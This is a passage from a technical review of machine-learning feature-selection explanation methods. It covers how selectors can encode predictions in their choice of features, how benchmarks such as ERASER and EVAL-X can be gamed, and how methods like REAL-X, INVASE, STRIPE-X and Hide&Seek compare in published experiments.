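P2P avoids the gap between surrogate and black box by having no separate black box. The classifier that receives the selected regions also makes the final prediction, and it trains on real labels rather than another model's predictions. Vandenhirtz and Vogt argue that when a method approximates an existing model, it is unclear whether the two behave alike.

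This largely solves the copied-feature problem for the classifier. If it receives only the admission form's troponin entry, it cannot have used the laboratory entry. But the hospital must replace its black box to use P2P, and P2P can't explain a decision that an older model made last year.

The whole model also includes the selector, which processes the full input. In an example from Puli and colleagues, the selector shows the classifier a patient's height when the full record makes pneumonia likely, and hair colour when the record makes a cold likely. A classifier trained with this selector can diagnose patients as accurately as one given the full record. The explanation correctly lists everything the classifier received, but omits the symptoms and laboratory results that led to the diagnosis.

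Vandenhirtz and Vogt accept that a claim of built-in interpretability needs proof. They test it by removing the selected pixels in order of importance, or by adding them one by one to a dark image, and checking whether the classifier keeps its original prediction. This measures how much the classifier depends on the pixels it received, but it can't detect whether the selector chose them because of something in the hidden part of the image.

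Random-mask training would make height useless as a code for pneumonia, but the selector could still use a feature to choose which others to show and then leave that feature out of the explanation, as REAL-X did with the coloured patches. In SUWR, neither network processes anything that the explanation leaves out, so the whole model's prediction depends only on the features shown.

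## Whether the scores for explanations can be trusted

Nobody can check thousands of masks by eye, so researchers compare selectors by a score. Usually they give the selected features to a model and measure how well it predicts. This model can be the black box, a model retrained on inputs masked by the selector, or a model trained on randomly masked inputs. An explanation that scores well with one of these models may score badly with another.

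### The black box as judge

Post-hoc accuracy, which Chen and colleagues used for L2X, scores explanations by running the black box itself on the blanked records. The black box doesn't adapt to the selector, so it can't learn a code in which the selector's choice of features signals the prediction. But it wasn't trained on blanked records either, so its predictions on them may be unreliable.

In the two-bit hospital record, the black box outputs 1 only if troponin is raised and the scan is abnormal. If the explanation always selects troponin, the scan is replaced with zero, which means "normal", so the black box outputs 0 for everyone. This matches its original output for 55% of patients. An empty explanation also scores 55%, even though knowing a patient's troponin alone is enough to predict the black box's output correctly 95% of the time.

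Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, deliberately exploited the black box's unconstrained behavior on texts with words removed. They studied two scores from ERASER, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers. Sufficiency is the classifier's confidence in its predicted label given only the selected words, minus its confidence given the full text. Comprehensiveness is how much the confidence falls from its full-text value when the selected words are removed. If a classifier is 70% confident that a review is positive, and 40% confident without the selected words, comprehensiveness is 0.3. The two scores can add up to at most 1.

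In one experiment, researchers wrapped a classifier of film reviews in a program that detects whether the input is a full review, only the words selected as an explanation, or only the leftover words. The program returns the classifier's usual answer for a full review, a confidence of 1 in the label for the selected words, and a confidence of 0 for the leftover words. Predictions and explanations for full reviews hardly changed, but the combined score for LIME's explanations rose from 0.37 to 0.82. The score for randomly chosen words rose from −0.05 to 0.77, well above LIME's score without the wrapper.

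A developer would have to build such a wrapper on purpose, so ordinary classifiers are probably not this misleading. Still, two classifiers that make the same prediction on every real review can get completely different scores for their explanations.

### Retraining the judge

ROAR ("remove and retrain") avoids unfamiliar inputs by training a new model on the altered records. Later papers differ on which features this model receives. Hsia and colleagues say ROAR removes the most important features, and they list "keep and retrain" as a separate test introduced in the same 2019 paper. In 2021, Jethani and colleagues used the name ROAR for retraining on the selected features. Puli and colleagues use it for retraining on the features that were not selected, so a good explanation should leave the new model unable to predict the label. They say FRESH, a 2020 method for text, does the same but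 deletes the selected words instead of masking them.

A judge retrained on the selected features can learn to predict from which features were selected, rather than from their values, just as a jointly trained surrogate can. If a selector keeps age for high-risk patients and nothing for everyone else, the judge can predict risk perfectly from whether age was kept, without using the patient's age.

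Retraining on the leftover features has the opposite effect on this code. The gap where age used to be reveals that the patient is high-risk, so the judge predicts well and the selector gets a bad score. But neither version detects a hidden switch. In the three-bit example, where c determines whether the label follows a or b, an ideal retrained judge would reach these log-likelihoods:

| What the selector shows | Judge retrained on the shown bits (higher is better) | Judge retrained on the hidden bits (lower is better) |
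|---|---|---|
| c and the bit it points to | −0.325 | −0.693 |
| Only the bit c points to | −0.325 | −0.693 |
| Always a | −0.611 | −0.509 |
| Always c | −0.693 | −0.509 |

Leaving out c doesn't worsen the score in either column, so the disagreement over what ROAR and FRESH retrain on doesn't matter here. Puli and colleagues prove the result for the hidden bits, showing that once the selector has taken the bit that c points to, the other two give no information about the label.

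### What EVAL-X detects

EVAL-X learns from random masks, so it catches crude codes such as L2X's single pixels.

Puli and colleagues distinguish two levels of detection. A score weakly detects encoding if no encoding explanation can achieve the best possible score. It strongly detects encoding if every explanation that doesn't encode scores higher than every one that does. ROAR and FRESH fail even weak detection, because the encoding explanation in the second row of the table ties for the best score.

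EVAL-X meets the weaker requirement but not the stronger one. In the three-bit example, it ranks the selector that shows only the bit c points to above the two selectors that hide no information in their choice, one always showing a and the other always showing c. The first selector uses c, which it doesn't show, to pick the bit more likely to match the label, and EVAL-X counts the matches without penalizing this hidden use of c.

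Even weak detection depends on using the log-likelihood. In their 2021 experiments, Jethani and colleagues reported accuracy and AUROC instead. In the three-bit example, a judge that predicts the shown bit is right 90% of the time whether or not it also receives c, so the encoding selector gets the best possible accuracy. It also gets the best possible AUROC, because receiving c makes the judge's predictions more confident without changing their order. In simulations, Puli and colleagues found several encoding explanations that tied with the best possible one on both measures.

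### STRIPE-X: charging for the information in the choice

To get strong detection, Puli and colleagues subtract a penalty from the EVAL-X score:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α E[ I(E_S; y | x_S) ].

The expectation is the average information that the choice of S gives about the label once the shown values are known, and the user sets the weight α. This information is zero exactly when the explanation does not encode.

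The three-bit selector shows a for half of the records with a = 1. It does so for 64% of those with label 1 and 17% of those with label 0, so its choice is related to the label. Averaged over all cases, the choice carries 0.102 nats of information about the label. With α = 20, the penalty lowers the selector's score from −0.441 to about −2.48. Always showing a and always showing c incur no penalty, so both now rank above it.

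In practice, a second model has to estimate the penalty. It predicts whether the selector would choose S, once from the shown values alone and once with the label added. The more the label changes this prediction, the larger the penalty.

STRIPE-X can also detect encoding without comparing explanations. If an explanation doesn't encode, its exact score is never lower than minus the label's entropy, which is −0.693 for two equally common labels. A lower score therefore indicates encoding, provided the estimates are good.

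The weight α is harder to justify. In the three-bit example, any α above about 2.5 ranks the encoding selector last. Puli and colleagues used 20 throughout because that value ranked the explanations they knew to be encoding below those they knew were not. The score's success on those same examples is therefore weaker evidence that it can be trusted.

Their theorem also guarantees only that for each pair of explanations, one encoding and one not, some α is large enough to rank the encoding one lower. The same α may not work for every pair. Suppose a selector shows c and the bit it points to for 999 records in 1,000, but hides c for the remaining one, chosen at random. This counts as encoding, yet α would have to be several million to rank it below always showing c alone. I doubt anyone would want that ranking, since c alone gives no information about the label, so strong detection may be too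 strict a requirement.

### Dogs, cats and film reviews

Puli and colleagues compared the scores on their four-patch images, where the colour on the left determines which of two photographs on the right sets the label. They built the explanations by hand, so they knew which ones encoded. Higher is better in every column:

| What the explanation shows | Does it encode? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
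|---|---|---|---|---|
| The colour and the photograph it points to | No | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the lower photograph | No | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Only the photograph the colour points to | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| The patch that best reproduces the full image's prediction | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| The upper or lower colour patch, depending on the likelier label | Yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |

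EVAL-X ranks the position code in the last row below the non-encoding explanation that always shows the lower photograph, but ranks the other two encoding explanations above it. ROAR scores those two the same as the best explanation. Only STRIPE-X ranks all three encoding explanations below all the others.

The estimates behind this success were rough. The colour and the right photograph together determine the label, so a perfect judge would score close to 0 in the first row, not −0.34. In the third row, the penalty of 0.46 implies that the choice carries 0.023 nats of information. If each photograph left no doubt about which animal it showed, the exact figure would be 0.216, about nine times as much. The large weight made up for this underestimate, since with a weight of eight, the explanation in the third row would again have ranked above always showing the lower photograph.

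The explanations that Llama 3 wrote for short film reviews were a more realistic test, because nobody had built the encoding in. The researchers scored the five most common selections of words, which covered 8,136 of the 10,000 reviews, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to make both estimates. The EVAL-X score was an unremarkable −0.497. But the choice of words carried 0.114 nats of information about the sentiment, which lowered the STRIPE-X score to −2.78, far below the alarm level.

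The cause was that Llama 3 left out the switch sentence. For a review that called the day "resplendent" and the film "hollow", it listed only "hollow". When a switch sentence at the end reversed the adjectives, it listed only "resplendent". STRIPE-X flagged the omission, but in reviews that the researchers had written to contain a switch. The score also can't show which words influenced Llama 3's answer, because it uses only the reviews, the labels and the listed words.

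### Gaming EVAL-X

Hsia and colleagues found two ways to get high EVAL-X scores for untrustworthy explanations. They used longer film reviews and measured accuracy and AUROC. In 2021, Jethani and colleagues had treated a sharp drop from the classifier's accuracy to EVAL-X's as the sign of encoding, and Hsia and colleagues set the limit for that drop at 10%.

Their simpler trick needs only the classifier's predicted label. For each word in the review, it compares how often the word occurs in training reviews with that label and in the others, then selects the words with the highest ratios. The classifier itself was 92.5% accurate, and these are the averages over five EVAL-X models:

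| Words selected | EVAL-X accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% |
| 5 | 77.6% |
| 10 | 83.7% |
| 20 | 89.4% |
| 50 | 91.7% |
| 100 | 92.4% |

The trick escapes detection from ten words onwards, though only narrowly at ten, where accuracy varied by about five points between models.

The other trick exploits EVAL-X, the model used to score the explanations. Someone with access to EVAL-X can search each review for a single word that makes it output the label the classifier predicted. If every review contains such a word, EVAL-X's accuracy equals the classifier's. To try the trick without access, Hsia and colleagues trained four imitations of EVAL-X and chose words by majority vote among them. With one word per review, EVAL-X's accuracy was 84.0%, against 89.0% for the predictions the words were meant to convey. With ten words, it was 80.0% against 92.5%, and the trick would have been detected. With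 a hundred words, EVAL-X's accuracy was 91.0%.

One reply to this criticism is Puli and colleagues' theorem that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score does not encode. I think the theorem answers less of the criticism than it seems to, because it is about the log-likelihood, while the tricks target accuracy and AUROC. For accuracy, a word only has to push the judge past 50% for the correct label. If a word makes the judge assign 55% to the correct label for a positive review, the prediction counts as correct, but its log-likelihood is −0.60, hardly better than the −0.69 for showing nothing. Reporting the log-likelihood would probably expose many of the single-word explanations.

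The theorem also assumes a perfect judge. Puli and colleagues give a counterexample in which the label depends on whether two bits differ, and two other features are pure noise. If a badly trained judge always outputs 1 when given one noise feature and 0 when given the other, a selector can get a perfect score by showing it whichever noise feature produces the right label.

Selecting typical words raises a different problem, which a better judge would not solve. The method would select the same words for any classifier that made the same predictions, so a high score is not evidence that the black box used them. The score may still be accurate, since a word such as "wonderful" does predict a positive review.

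### Explanations that already know the answer

Many popular methods, including LIME and SHAP, explain one class at a time by scoring how much each feature supports it. If someone requests an explanation for the true label, the method can leave out features that count against it. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) gives the example of a discharge summary containing the phrase "denies chest pain". The full summary might imply a 55% chance of readmission, but without the word "denies" the chance might seem to be 80%.

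A leak of this kind can make part of a record score better than the whole record. In the proof, one feature is a random number between 0 and 1, the other is always one half, and the probability of label 1 is the average of the two. The explanation shows the random number when that number favours the actual label, and the constant otherwise. Its expected log-likelihood is −0.550, which is higher than the −0.650 for both features together.

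Explaining the predicted class instead of the true one removes the label leak on average, because the explanation then depends only on the record, and processing a record cannot add information about its label. The explanation can still mislead about individual patients. If a model puts a patient's risk of death at 52%, the highlighted passages might all point towards death, and a doctor in a hurry would miss the nearly equal evidence for survival.

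Jethani and colleagues tested this on heart recordings, photographs of the retina and discharge summaries. They scored the explanations with a model that, like EVAL-X, was trained on random masks. They ranked each record's features, gave this model a growing share of the top ones, and measured the log-likelihood at each step. When seven class-specific methods received the true labels, many scored higher with part of the record than with the whole record, on all three datasets.

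A faulty judge could also make explanations score higher than the full record, so the researchers tested two methods that never receive the label. If the judge were perfect, these methods could not beat the full record. One beat it slightly on the retinal photographs, and the other did so on the discharge summaries. Their margins were smaller than those of the methods that receive the label, so the researchers attribute most of the larger margins to leakage.

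On complete photographs, the retinal judge performed about as well as the original classifier (AUROC 0.951 against 0.947), but this is little evidence of how well it handles partial ones. Jethani and colleagues suggest that the judge may learn more easily from fewer features.

The test set may also be part of the cause. In the full dataset, 73.5% of the photographs showed no diabetic eye disease, but the test set had equal numbers of all five grades of severity. The proof that the full record always scores best assumes that the judge's probabilities are correct for the data it is tested on. Giving each grade a probability of one fifth would score −1.61 on this test set. Averaged over all explanation sizes, five of the ten methods scored worse than that, even though the judge was given real parts of the photograph.

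### Known answers and expert opinions

On synthetic data, explanations can be scored without a judge by comparing them with the features in the rule that generates the labels. L2X and INVASE clearly failed on such data, because they often left out a switch feature that influences every label.

The list of features in the rule is still not always the right explanation. In Syn2, the probability of label 1 is

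1 / (1 + exp(x_3² + x_4² + x_5² + x_6² − 4)).

If x_3 is 3, this probability is below 1% whatever the other three values are. An explanation that shows only x_3 is then almost sufficient to predict the label, but its true positive rate is 25%. A selector gets a higher rate by listing every feature in the rule, even when the goal is to find the smallest set that predicts the label.

A selector can also choose the correct features merely to send a signal, as the three-bit code did when it showed the switch. And the list of correct features describes how the researchers made the labels, which may differ from what a black box trained on those labels learned. A faithful explanation of the black box would then get a lower score.

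Expert ratings work on real data, but they can miss a selector that encodes the prediction in its choice of features. In 2021, Jethani and colleagues asked two radiologists to rank four methods on 50 chest X-rays by whether the selected regions gave enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. Radiologists can easily reject a crude code, such as selecting an empty corner of the image. But a selector could show the left edge of the heart for sick patients and the right edge for healthy ones, and each image would look reasonable. To notice the pattern, the radiologists would have to compare many patients or see how the selection changes when someone alters the hidden part of an image.

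Such ratings also measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, and sometimes no relevant expert knowledge exists. Jethani and colleagues noted in 2023 that a neural network can predict diabetes from a heart recording, although doctors do not yet know which part of the signal indicates the disease.

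## How much the remedies change the selected features

Random-mask training makes its largest measured difference on images. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained four selector methods on 60,000 handwritten digits and tested them on another 10,000. The methods were L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and a joint control, BASE-X, so the gap between BASE-X and REAL-X is the best estimate of what the random masks contribute. A model that received the full image classified 97.8% of the digits correctly.

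| Method | Accuracy of its own surrogate | Accuracy of EVAL-X on the same pixels |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |

The methods score nearly the same when each is evaluated with its own surrogate, but REAL-X scores about 30 points higher than BASE-X when both are evaluated with EVAL-X. Images of the selected pixels also favor REAL-X. BASE-X encoded 1s and 7s by keeping very few pixels or none, which is enough for a surrogate that has learned this encoding but useless to a reader. REAL-X kept pixels along the strokes or in the places where similar digits differ.

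L2X collapsed partly because the rule for choosing settings favoured the fewest pixels. L2X could have kept up to 200, but it could qualify with one by encoding the prediction in its choice of pixel. The experiment doesn't show how well L2X would have scored under EVAL-X with 50 pixels.

INVASE's 50.3% is harder to interpret. INVASE kept much the same set of pixels for every digit, which Jethani and colleagues take as a sign that it optimized poorly over so many pixels. But a mask that never changes cannot encode the prediction. If INVASE's masks had been identical, a perfect evaluator would have matched the 93.1% of INVASE's surrogate, and the drop to 50.3% would have been EVAL-X's own error on a kind of mask that was rare in its training. The masks did vary somewhat, so the drop may reflect both encoding and EVAL-X's error, and it may overstate how much INVASE was encoding.

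### Chest X-rays and two radiologists

The second image test used 5,600 chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. The selectors chose blocks of pixels, and 300 X-rays were left for the final test.

| Method | Own accuracy | Own AUROC | EVAL-X accuracy | EVAL-X AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 78.0% | 0.887 | – | – |
| REAL-X | 75.0% | 0.838 | 70.3% | 0.777 |
| L2X | 75.0% | 0.848 | 54.0% | 0.581 |
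| INVASE | 74.3% | 0.819 | 52.3% | 0.548 |
| BASE-X | 74.3% | 0.818 | 51.7% | 0.595 |

With 300 test images, chance can move an accuracy by about three points either way. The accuracies of the three joint methods are therefore indistinguishable from one another and barely better than guessing, while REAL-X's lead of 16 to 19 points is far too large to be due to chance. *Learning Accurate ML Explanations with Real-X and Eval-X* attributes the low scores to encoding by all three joint methods.

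The two radiologists saw the four selections for each X-ray in random order and ranked them on whether they showed enough for a diagnosis. They could rank selections as tied.

| Method | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| REAL-X | 1.08 |
| BASE-X | 2.29 |
| INVASE | 2.85 |
| L2X | 3.57 |

An average rank of 1.08 means that the radiologists put REAL-X first almost every time. Their ranking differs from EVAL-X's below first place, since L2X had the best EVAL-X accuracy of the joint methods but the radiologists ranked it last. L2X kept only ten blocks per image, and methods that show more of the image have an advantage when radiologists judge whether the information is sufficient.

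### One missing feature

Nobody has a list of the correct pixels for an X-ray, so the image tests can't show exactly which features a remedy adds. The synthetic tasks Syn4 to Syn6 can, because researchers wrote the rules for the labels. Jethani and colleagues ran these tasks in 2021, and Ellinson and colleagues ran them again in 2026, reporting the median of 20 runs. Each cell gives the true positive rate and then the false discovery rate, in percent:

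| Method and year | Syn4 | Syn5 | Syn6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X, 2021 | 98.4 / 10.7 | 96.7 / 6.3 | 93.5 / 2.6 |
| INVASE, 2021 | 80.6 / 1.3 | 80.4 / 3.1 | 86.3 / 1.1 |
| BASE-X, 2021 | 84.7 / 1.3 | 75.6 / 1.6 | 83.5 / 1.1 |
| L2X, 2021 | 78.5 / 22.0 | 81.1 / 20.2 | 81.0 / 19.0 |
| REAL-X, 2026 | 98 / 15 | 88 / 9 | 91 / 4 |
| INVASE, 2026 | 90 / 4 | 83 / 1 | 90 / 9 |
| L2X, 2026 | 44 / 65 | 53 / 57 | 53 / 47 |
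| Hide&Seek, 2026 | 99 / 4 | 97 / 3 | 98 / 4 |

REAL-X selected the switch for every record in both years, and Hide&Seek's median selection rate for the switch was also 100%. The joint methods often left the switch out.

The switch feature accounts for most of what BASE-X and INVASE missed on Syn6 in 2021. Every Syn6 record has five relevant features, so leaving out the switch for 72.8% of records lowered BASE-X's true positive rate by 14.6 percentage points, out of a total shortfall of 16.5 points from a perfect rate. For INVASE, the switch accounts for 12.5 of the 13.7 missing points.

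INVASE's 2026 figures even suggest how it hides the switch. On Syn4 and Syn5, five features matter when the switch is positive and three when it is negative. Suppose a selector finds everything except the switch, which it drops for half of the records:

| When the selector drops the switch | True positive rate on Syn4 and Syn5 |
|---|---|
| Whenever it is positive | 90.0% |
| Whenever it is negative | 83.3% |
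| For a random half of the records | 86.7% |

INVASE's medians were 90% on Syn4 and 83% on Syn5. These match a selector that drops the switch on one side of zero, as in the proof of Theorem A.1, better than one that drops it at random. Ellinson and colleagues also trained each method once on a million records instead of 10,000, and INVASE's rates were 90%, 84% and 90%. INVASE still dropped the switch with the extra data, as one would expect if the fault lies in the objective.

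On tasks without a switch, random masks have little to correct and can make selection less accurate. In the 2026 runs on Syn1 to Syn3, INVASE's median false discovery rate was zero on all three tasks, while REAL-X's was 9%, 4% and 1%, respectively. On Syn3, REAL-X also found only 82% of the relevant features, compared with 91% for INVASE. Hide&Seek found at least 99% of the relevant features on all three tasks and selected no irrelevant ones.

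In the 2021 experiments, selecting the switch hardly changed the accuracy of predictions. On Syn4, EVAL-X was right for 68.6% of records with REAL-X's features and 68.5% with BASE-X's, even though BASE-X left out the switch for 65% of records. Comparing the two methods by accuracy alone would therefore not have shown the remedy's effect.

### Why REAL-X's lead shrank

REAL-X's lead over INVASE in true positive rate fell from 17.8, 16.3 and 7.2 points in 2021 to 8, 5 and 1 in 2026. The lead shrank on Syn4 because INVASE found more of the relevant features, and on Syn5 mostly because REAL-X found fewer.

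Tuning is an obvious suspect. Jethani and colleagues tuned the penalty weight separately for each task, while Ellinson and colleagues gave each method one weight for all the synthetic tasks:

| Method | Penalty weight in 2021 (Syn4, Syn5, Syn6) | Penalty weight in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 0.05, 0.05, 0.1 | 0.15 |
| INVASE | 0.2, 0.15, 0.2 | 0.1 |

A higher weight makes a selector drop features, so both changes tend to reduce REAL-X's lead. They can't fully explain the results, though, because a higher weight should also have reduced the share of irrelevant features that REAL-X selected, and that share rose on all three tasks.

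Training length and network size also differed. The 2021 runs trained every method for 1,000 passes through the data, while Ellinson and colleagues list 500 for REAL-X and 10,000 for INVASE. Nobody has varied these choices one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

The penalty weights also make the 2021 control harder to interpret. BASE-X's weights were 0.15, 0.125 and 0.2, two to three times REAL-X's, so REAL-X may have selected some of its extra features, relevant and irrelevant, only because its penalty was lower. This doubt applies less to the switch, because the joint objective favours leaving the switch out of the selection at any penalty weight above zero.

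The 2026 value for INVASE came from the original INVASE paper, and it was a generous choice. Had Ellinson and colleagues picked the weight with the best AUROC, as someone without the answers would do, they would have used 0.45 or 0.95 and INVASE would have selected worse features. They saw how much this matters when they added 89 columns of noise to the data. The table gives F1 scores:

| Method, with 100 features | Syn1 | Syn4 | Syn5 | Syn6 |
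|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide&Seek | 90 | 66 | 77 | 70 |
| Ten Hide&Seek models averaged | 100 | 73 | 79 | 75 |
| REAL-X | 48 | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| INVASE, weight that tuning suggested (1.2) | 0 | 53 | 63 | 84 |
| INVASE, best weight in hindsight (0.6) | 100 | 63 | 75 | 85 |

On Syn1, INVASE gets everything right with one weight and nothing right with the other. The choice of weight changes its score by 10 points on Syn4 and 12 on Syn5, about as much as the remedies do in many of these comparisons. INVASE also does best on Syn6 with either weight, despite its trouble with switches. When most of the columns are noise, excluding them can matter more than selecting the switch.

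The two papers' results differ most for L2X. Its true positive rate on Syn4 was 78.5% in 2021 and 44% in 2026, although it kept five features in 2026 and only four in 2021. Picking five of the 11 features at random would give a rate of 45%. In the 2026 runs, L2X took three seconds to train and explain 10,000 records, compared with 76 seconds for REAL-X and 79 minutes for INVASE. When Ellinson and colleagues gave it a million training records, its rates rose to 83%, 90% and 91%. L2X was probably not trained properly in the smaller runs, so Hide&Seek's large lead over it in those runs is poor evidence about joint training.

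### When the features are correlated

All the synthetic results so far used independent features, which is the easy case for Hide&Seek's marginal draws. Ellinson and colleagues tested harder cases by raising the correlation between every pair of features from 0 to 0.9. Hide&Seek kept the highest average F1 score throughout. The table shows how often each method selected the switch, in percent, averaged over one run each of Syn4, Syn5 and Syn6:

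| Correlation | Hide&Seek | REAL-X | INVASE | L2X | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 54.7 | 57.7 | 81.3 | 17.9 |
| 0.1 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 5.9 | 55.7 | 82.4 | 15.6 |
| 0.2 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 72.0 | 57.8 | 85.0 | 19.6 |
| 0.3 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 56.1 | 54.7 | 81.5 | 28.5 |
| 0.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 69.5 | 61.3 | 80.2 | 21.0 |
| 0.5 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 78.8 | 57.1 | 82.0 | 33.9 |
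| 0.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.7 | 56.3 | 84.1 | 37.2 |
| 0.7 | 100.0 | 96.7 | 68.8 | 55.4 | 90.1 | 67.5 |
| 0.8 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 78.6 | 53.8 | 90.6 | 93.6 |
| 0.9 | 99.4 | 99.3 | 84.4 | 55.5 | 96.7 | 87.5 |

The bottom row is the hardest test of Hide&Seek. With a correlation of 0.9, four kept features predict a real value of the switch to within about 0.35 standard deviations, while a marginal draw misses that prediction by about 1.37, nearly four times as much. A surrogate could therefore often distinguish a replacement from a real value, and the selector could have exploited this by dropping the switch only when its value was on one side of zero. The selector evidently did not learn to do this. This is decent evidence that marginal draws are safe in practice on small tabular problems, even though they offer no guarantee.

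Apart from the outlier of 5.9%, INVASE's switch rate tends to rise with the correlation. This trend is hard to interpret because INVASE can select any number of features, and the switch rate doesn't show how many irrelevant ones it selected.

Ellinson and colleagues also tried knockoffs in place of marginal draws, on the grounds that knockoffs come closer to conditional sampling. With independent features the false discovery rates were the same for both. The true positive rates were:

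| Replacement values | Syn1 | Syn2 | Syn3 | Syn4 | Syn5 | Syn6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal draws | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 97 | 98 |
| Knockoffs | 99 | 100 | 98 | 99 | 96 | 89 |

Marginal draws matched or beat knockoffs on every task. The only sizeable gap was nine points on Syn6, probably due to the separate network trained to generate the knockoffs, or to luck in training. It can't reflect a weakness in the idea of knockoffs, because fresh marginal draws are already valid knockoffs when the features are independent. Marginal draws also did better with correlated features, where the two methods differ, but a knockoff generator is only a substitute for an exact conditional sampler.

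### Credit cards and house prices

Real data has messier correlations than a single number can describe. For their next test, Ellinson and colleagues took the records of 30,000 credit-card customers and generated artificial labels with the rules of Syn1 to Syn6. Ten features came from the credit limit, the monthly bills and the payments, many of them highly correlated, and the customer's age was the switch. These are the median F1 scores over 20 runs:

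| Rule | Hide&Seek | INVASE | REAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syn1 | 99 | 100 | 86 |
| Syn2 | 67 | 100 | 59 |
| Syn3 | 100 | 99 | 69 |
| Syn4 | 74 | 57 | 62 |
| Syn5 | 81 | 74 | 66 |
| Syn6 | 71 | 62 | 52 |

REAL-X scored below INVASE on five of the six rules, including two of the three with a switch. On Syn6 it found only 48% of the relevant features. So a method that removes the incentive to hide the switch can still select worse features than one that keeps that incentive. Hide&Seek scored highest on all three switch rules, but scored 33 points below INVASE on Syn2.

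The Syn2 result may reflect the scoring more than the methods. The label depends on four consecutive monthly bills, and customers' bills change little from month to month, so two bills may predict it about as well as four. A selector that looks for the smallest sufficient subset should then leave out the other two, but the F1 score counts those omissions as errors. REAL-X found 49% of the relevant features, about two of the four, yet its predictions had a higher AUROC than those of INVASE, which found all four (0.878 against 0.863).

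A similar test on Californian housing data had a switch with three settings. Longitude determined whether an area's label depended on room counts, on population and occupancy, or on income and the age of the houses. Ellinson and colleagues tuned all three selector methods over the same nine penalty weights, which makes this one of the fairer comparisons in their paper. Over ten runs, the medians were:

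| Method | True positive rate | False discovery rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide&Seek | 97% | 17% | 88 |
| INVASE | 84% | 17% | 83 |
| REAL-X | 79% | 10% | 83 |

Here INVASE and REAL-X tie on F1, with INVASE finding more of the relevant features and REAL-X selecting fewer irrelevant ones.

The differences are smaller with real labels. In predicting which credit-card customers actually defaulted, the AUROC was 0.770 for Hide&Seek, 0.771 for INVASE and 0.756 for REAL-X. In a dataset of 572 breast tumours with 100 genes each, Hide&Seek, REAL-X and SHAP all ranked ESR1 first and CCNB2 second, while INVASE ranked them in the opposite order. Earlier studies had linked both genes to breast cancer, so any reasonable method should find them.

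Lower down the list, the choice of method matters a lot. Hide&Seek and REAL-X share only five of their ten highest-ranked genes, and Hide&Seek and INVASE share three. No one knows the right list, so the disagreement doesn't show which method to believe. A biologist who used only one method couldn't tell from its results that the other eight genes depend so heavily on that choice.

### Filling gaps with samples

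The LEX experiments isolate the effect of the replacement values better than the Hide&Seek experiments. On Syn4 to Syn6, Senetaire and colleagues compared replacement values drawn from a standard normal distribution with two kinds of zero-filling. One used joint training, as in L2X and INVASE, and the other used random masks, as in REAL-X. Every treatment had to select the same number of features, so none could gain by selecting more. They repeated each comparison on five generated datasets, with two to nine features selected.

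With sampling, the selector chose better features once it could keep about five, the number that the hardest records need. On Syn6, sampling beat both zero-filling treatments from that size up and also gave more accurate predictions. On Syn4, its advantage began at about the same size. On Syn5, it was usually ahead, but its results varied more between datasets. With fewer features, the advantage was absent or unreliable, which fits the earlier finding that a tight size limit brings encoding back even with an honest surrogate.

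These tasks make sampling look better than it would on real data, because the standard normal draws are exactly right for them. On real data, a model has to supply the draws, and its errors carry over to the selector.

Senetaire and colleagues also varied the constant on Syn6, training models that filled the gaps with values from −10 to 9 instead of zero. Both the quality of the selections and the accuracy dropped sharply once the constant left the range from −1 to 1, for joint and random-mask training alike, even though an unusual constant should make gaps easier to recognize. The choice of constant would not affect a perfect surrogate, so the drop must come from how real networks train. REAL-X's good results with zero therefore don't carry over to every constant a user might pick.

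In a test on images, Senetaire and colleagues placed a handwritten digit next to a picture of a garment, in random order. The label was the digit in one version and the garment in another. Any pixel selected from the panel that doesn't determine the label counts as an error. They estimated that about 10% of the pixels should be enough to recognize the digit, since most of a digit's panel is black.

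At around that size, LEX selected fewer pixels from the wrong panel than either kind of zero-filling, LIME, SHAP or FastSHAP (a network that estimates Shapley values in a single pass). Its accuracy stayed close to the 97% of a classifier that received every pixel. This is good evidence that sampling discourages one kind of encoding. But a selector that encoded the digit in its choice of pixels inside the correct panel would make no errors on this test, so a low error rate doesn't rule out encoding.

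Sampling made no measurable difference on photographs of faces. The task was to predict whether a person was smiling, and selected pixels counted as correct if they fell in a box around the mouth. Accuracy and selections were similar whether the unselected pixels were replaced with samples from VAEAC, marginal draws or a constant. Senetaire and colleagues found the constant's selections less convincing to look at, but this is a judgment of plausibility.

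The lack of a difference may be due to the frozen classifier in this experiment, which left less encoding for sampling to prevent. If so, the result is not evidence against sampling, but it suggests that a good generative model is not always worth the effort when the predictor is fixed.

### Comparisons between rivals

In the papers that introduced them, REAL-X, LEX and Hide&Seek each came out ahead on most tests, as did SUWR in its own. The researchers need not have done anything improper for this to happen. People know best how to tune the method they designed, and they tend to choose tests that show the fault it repairs. A result that survives in a rival's paper therefore deserves more weight. Four papers ran some of the same methods on Syn4, with these true positive and false discovery rates:

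| Paper and its own method | L2X | INVASE | REAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues, 2019 (INVASE) | 79.5 / 21.8 | 99.8 / 10.3 | – |
| Jethani and colleagues, 2021 (REAL-X) | 78.5 / 22.0 | 80.6 / 1.3 | 98.4 / 10.7 |
| Oosterhuis and colleagues, 2024 (SUWR) | 79.2 / 34.7 | 91 / 10.2 | 99.9 / 41.9 |
| Ellinson and colleagues, 2026 (Hide&Seek) | 44 / 65 | 90 / 4 | 98 / 15 |

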